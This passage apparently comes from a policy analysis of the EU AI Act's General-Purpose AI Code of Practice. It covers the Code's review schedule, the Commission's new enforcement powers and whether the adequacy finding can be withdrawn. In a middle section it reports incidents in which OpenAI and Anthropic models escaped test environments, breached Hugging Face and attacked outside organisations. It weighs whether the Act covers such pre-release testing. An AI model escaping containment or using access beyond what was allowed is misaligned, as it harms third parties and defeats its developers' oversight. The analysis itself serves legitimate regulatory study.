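The third would test the weakest part of the finding on Article 55. The European Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the Code's four specified risks. If two years of Model Reports contained no analysis of such a threat, that would be strong evidence that the Code's coverage of these risks has little effect in practice.

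None of the three would show that the Code makes models safer. Only a few companies file Model Reports, so one report could change a percentage considerably. The AI Office would therefore do better to publish plain counts.

Outsiders can't produce these figures because signatories send the full reports to the AI Office and publish at most summaries. The Act does, however, require every provider to publish its training summary. In January 2026, less than six months after that duty began, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that disclosures remained vague. The Code has no measure for this duty, but the criticism was possible only because the documents are public.

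### Reviews every two years

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office "will review the code at least every two years" and "may" facilitate formal updates, so a review can leave the text unchanged. CADE's summary of the opinion goes further, mentioning updates at least every two years. The first review is due by 10 July 2027 if the two years run from the Code's publication, or three weeks later if they run from the opinion.

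The FAQ gives technological developments, changes in the risk landscape, and experience with applying the Act as the reasons for an update. CADE gives almost the same list for the opinion, while Werner also mentions incidents involving general-purpose models. This difference hardly matters, because a serious incident would normally change the risk landscape or add to the experience. None of these reasons obliges the AI Office to start a revision.

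Article 56(8) is no stricter. It requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes "as appropriate", particularly in light of emerging standards.

The AI Office may also propose a streamlined process for reviews and updates. The first drafting round took most of a year, so a quicker process would help if the risks change suddenly. It could also leave rightsholders and civil society groups with fewer chances to comment, when they already had fewer than the providers.

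The AI Office could also issue guidance, as the FAQ allows it to clarify concepts in the Code. It could, for example, explain when a risk tier is "appropriate". The Commission's October 2026 work on interpreting Commitment 8 shows how such guidance can be prepared. Guidance might change companies' behaviour more than a small amendment would, and Article 56(6) would not require a new adequacy assessment because the Code's text would stay the same.

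### What had happened by December 2026

The Board held its tenth meeting on 18 November 2026. The European Commission's website lists the documents the Board has endorsed, including the 2025 assessment of the Code and the 2026 assessment of the code on AI-generated content. The list contains no monitoring report on the general-purpose AI Code and no second assessment of it. Signatories still follow the July 2025 text.

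Sixteen months is a long time to go without a published result when the duty is to monitor "regularly", although the AI Office could not compel companies to answer its questions for the first 12 months, until 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can now demand information under Article 91, with fines for incomplete or misleading answers. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model directly if that information is insufficient or if the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, raises an alert about systemic risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

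The Office has limited staff for this. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The EU's amending regulation now requires "adequate resources" for the Office's enforcement work, but leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure.

The Commission used the new powers quickly. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported in late August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. On 1 September, the Commission confirmed that it had written to dozens of companies (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, The Star, 2026). Twenty-six companies had signed the whole Code by August 2025, and fewer were still on the list a year later, so some recipients were probably non-signatories. The AI Office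 may therefore be able to compare how signatories and non-signatories manage the same risks.

In October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Code has rules on all three subjects, so the replies could give the Office its first substantial evidence of how signatories apply the Code, even if it asked for them in order to enforce the Act.

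OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials said on 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers began, that they were in talks with both companies. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites.

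On 4 December, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources in reporting that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. Officially, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

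### What the escapes can show about the Code

An incident at a signatory does not by itself show that the Code has a gap, because the company may have skipped a measure. If OpenAI or Anthropic followed every measure and its agent still escaped, either the Code lacks a necessary safeguard or some risk remains even with good safeguards. The public can't yet tell which of these happened. Borak also lists Meta, which never signed the Code, among the companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents, but three companies are too few to compare signatories with non-signatories.

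The incidents do suggest that the Code's coverage of test environments and model development deserves a closer look. None of the ten safety and security commitments is devoted to test environments. Commitment 6 is mainly about attackers who want to steal a model, but in these incidents the models attacked other organisations. Signatories must always analyse cyber offence and loss of control, which are two of the Code's four specified risks. But if the agents ran on unreleased models, they escaped during development, when the Code requires the least.

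It is disputed whether the Act covers a model before its release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape a test environment, and lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption excludes testing. That exemption, Article 2(8), applies to research, testing and development activity on a model before it is placed on the market. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55(1)(b) gives this view some support because it expressly includes systemic risks that stem from a model's development.

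The two provisions can be reconciled. The duties in Article 55 fall on providers, and a company becomes a model's provider by placing it on the market. It must then also have dealt with the risks of developing that model, but a prototype that never leaves the laboratory stays outside the Act. On this reading, a company would find it hard to invoke the exemption if the model that escaped during testing was already on sale in the EU. If the model was unreleased, the lawyers have the better argument, at least until release.

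The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test took place in such conditions once the agent reached other organisations' systems. The companies would probably reply that the rule on real-world testing is meant for planned trials, and that they had intended to keep the agent contained.

Whether the Act covers tests of unreleased models also affects the adequacy finding, because the Commission measured the Code's coverage against the Act. If the Act does not cover these tests, the Code did not have to either. The finding would stand however serious the incidents were, and only legislators could make containment during such tests compulsory. If the Act does cover them, the assessors accepted lighter rules for a phase in which models have since caused harm, and the Commission would have good reason to re-examine its conclusion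 on Article 55(1)(b). An investigation of two companies could therefore settle whether the Code had to cover these tests, which the 2025 assessment left open.

The replies may also help the AI Office check whether both companies met the Code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If the companies believed the exemption covered their tests, they may have thought they had nothing to report. A code may go further than the Act, so a revised Code could remove that doubt for signatories by applying the deadline to escapes during testing, whether or not the Act covers them.

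### Whether the Commission can withdraw the finding

Article 56 contains no procedure for withdrawing an adequacy finding, but the Commission probably doesn't need one. Its opinion is not binding, so the Commission can replace it, and according to CADE the opinion does not rule out a later reassessment. Since July 2026 the decision has belonged to the Commission, which must take utmost account of the Board's opinion. The Board could say that it had changed its mind, but this would not end the Commission's endorsement. The European Parliament and the Ombudswoman can only urge the Commission to act.

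The finding could also become wrong even if the Code stays the same. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art and cybersecurity that is "adequate", and both standards rise as attackers and models improve. The drafters partly allowed for this by making many of the Code's rules depend on the state of the art. But signatories' minimum security goal refers to a non-state group comparable to ten professionals with up to €1 million. If AI agents let a much smaller group mount the same attack, that minimum could become too low.

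If the Commission withdrew the finding, signatories would lose the main advantage of signing and would have to persuade the AI Office that their methods were adequate. Article 56 provides no transition period, so the Commission would have to decide how much time to give signatories. A company that had followed the endorsed text until then could still cite this in its defence if the Commission accused it of negligence.

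Article 56(9), as Taylor Wessing (2025) quotes it, would also let the Commission impose binding common rules on every provider, including Meta, after a negative finding. Without such rules, a withdrawal would mainly hurt the Code's signatories and have almost no effect on other providers. The Commission therefore has a strong reason to prefer guidance or a revision.

It could also limit a negative finding to one chapter, since it treated the chapters separately when it accepted xAI's partial signature. Companies could then keep using the Model Documentation Form while the drafters fixed the rules on testing.
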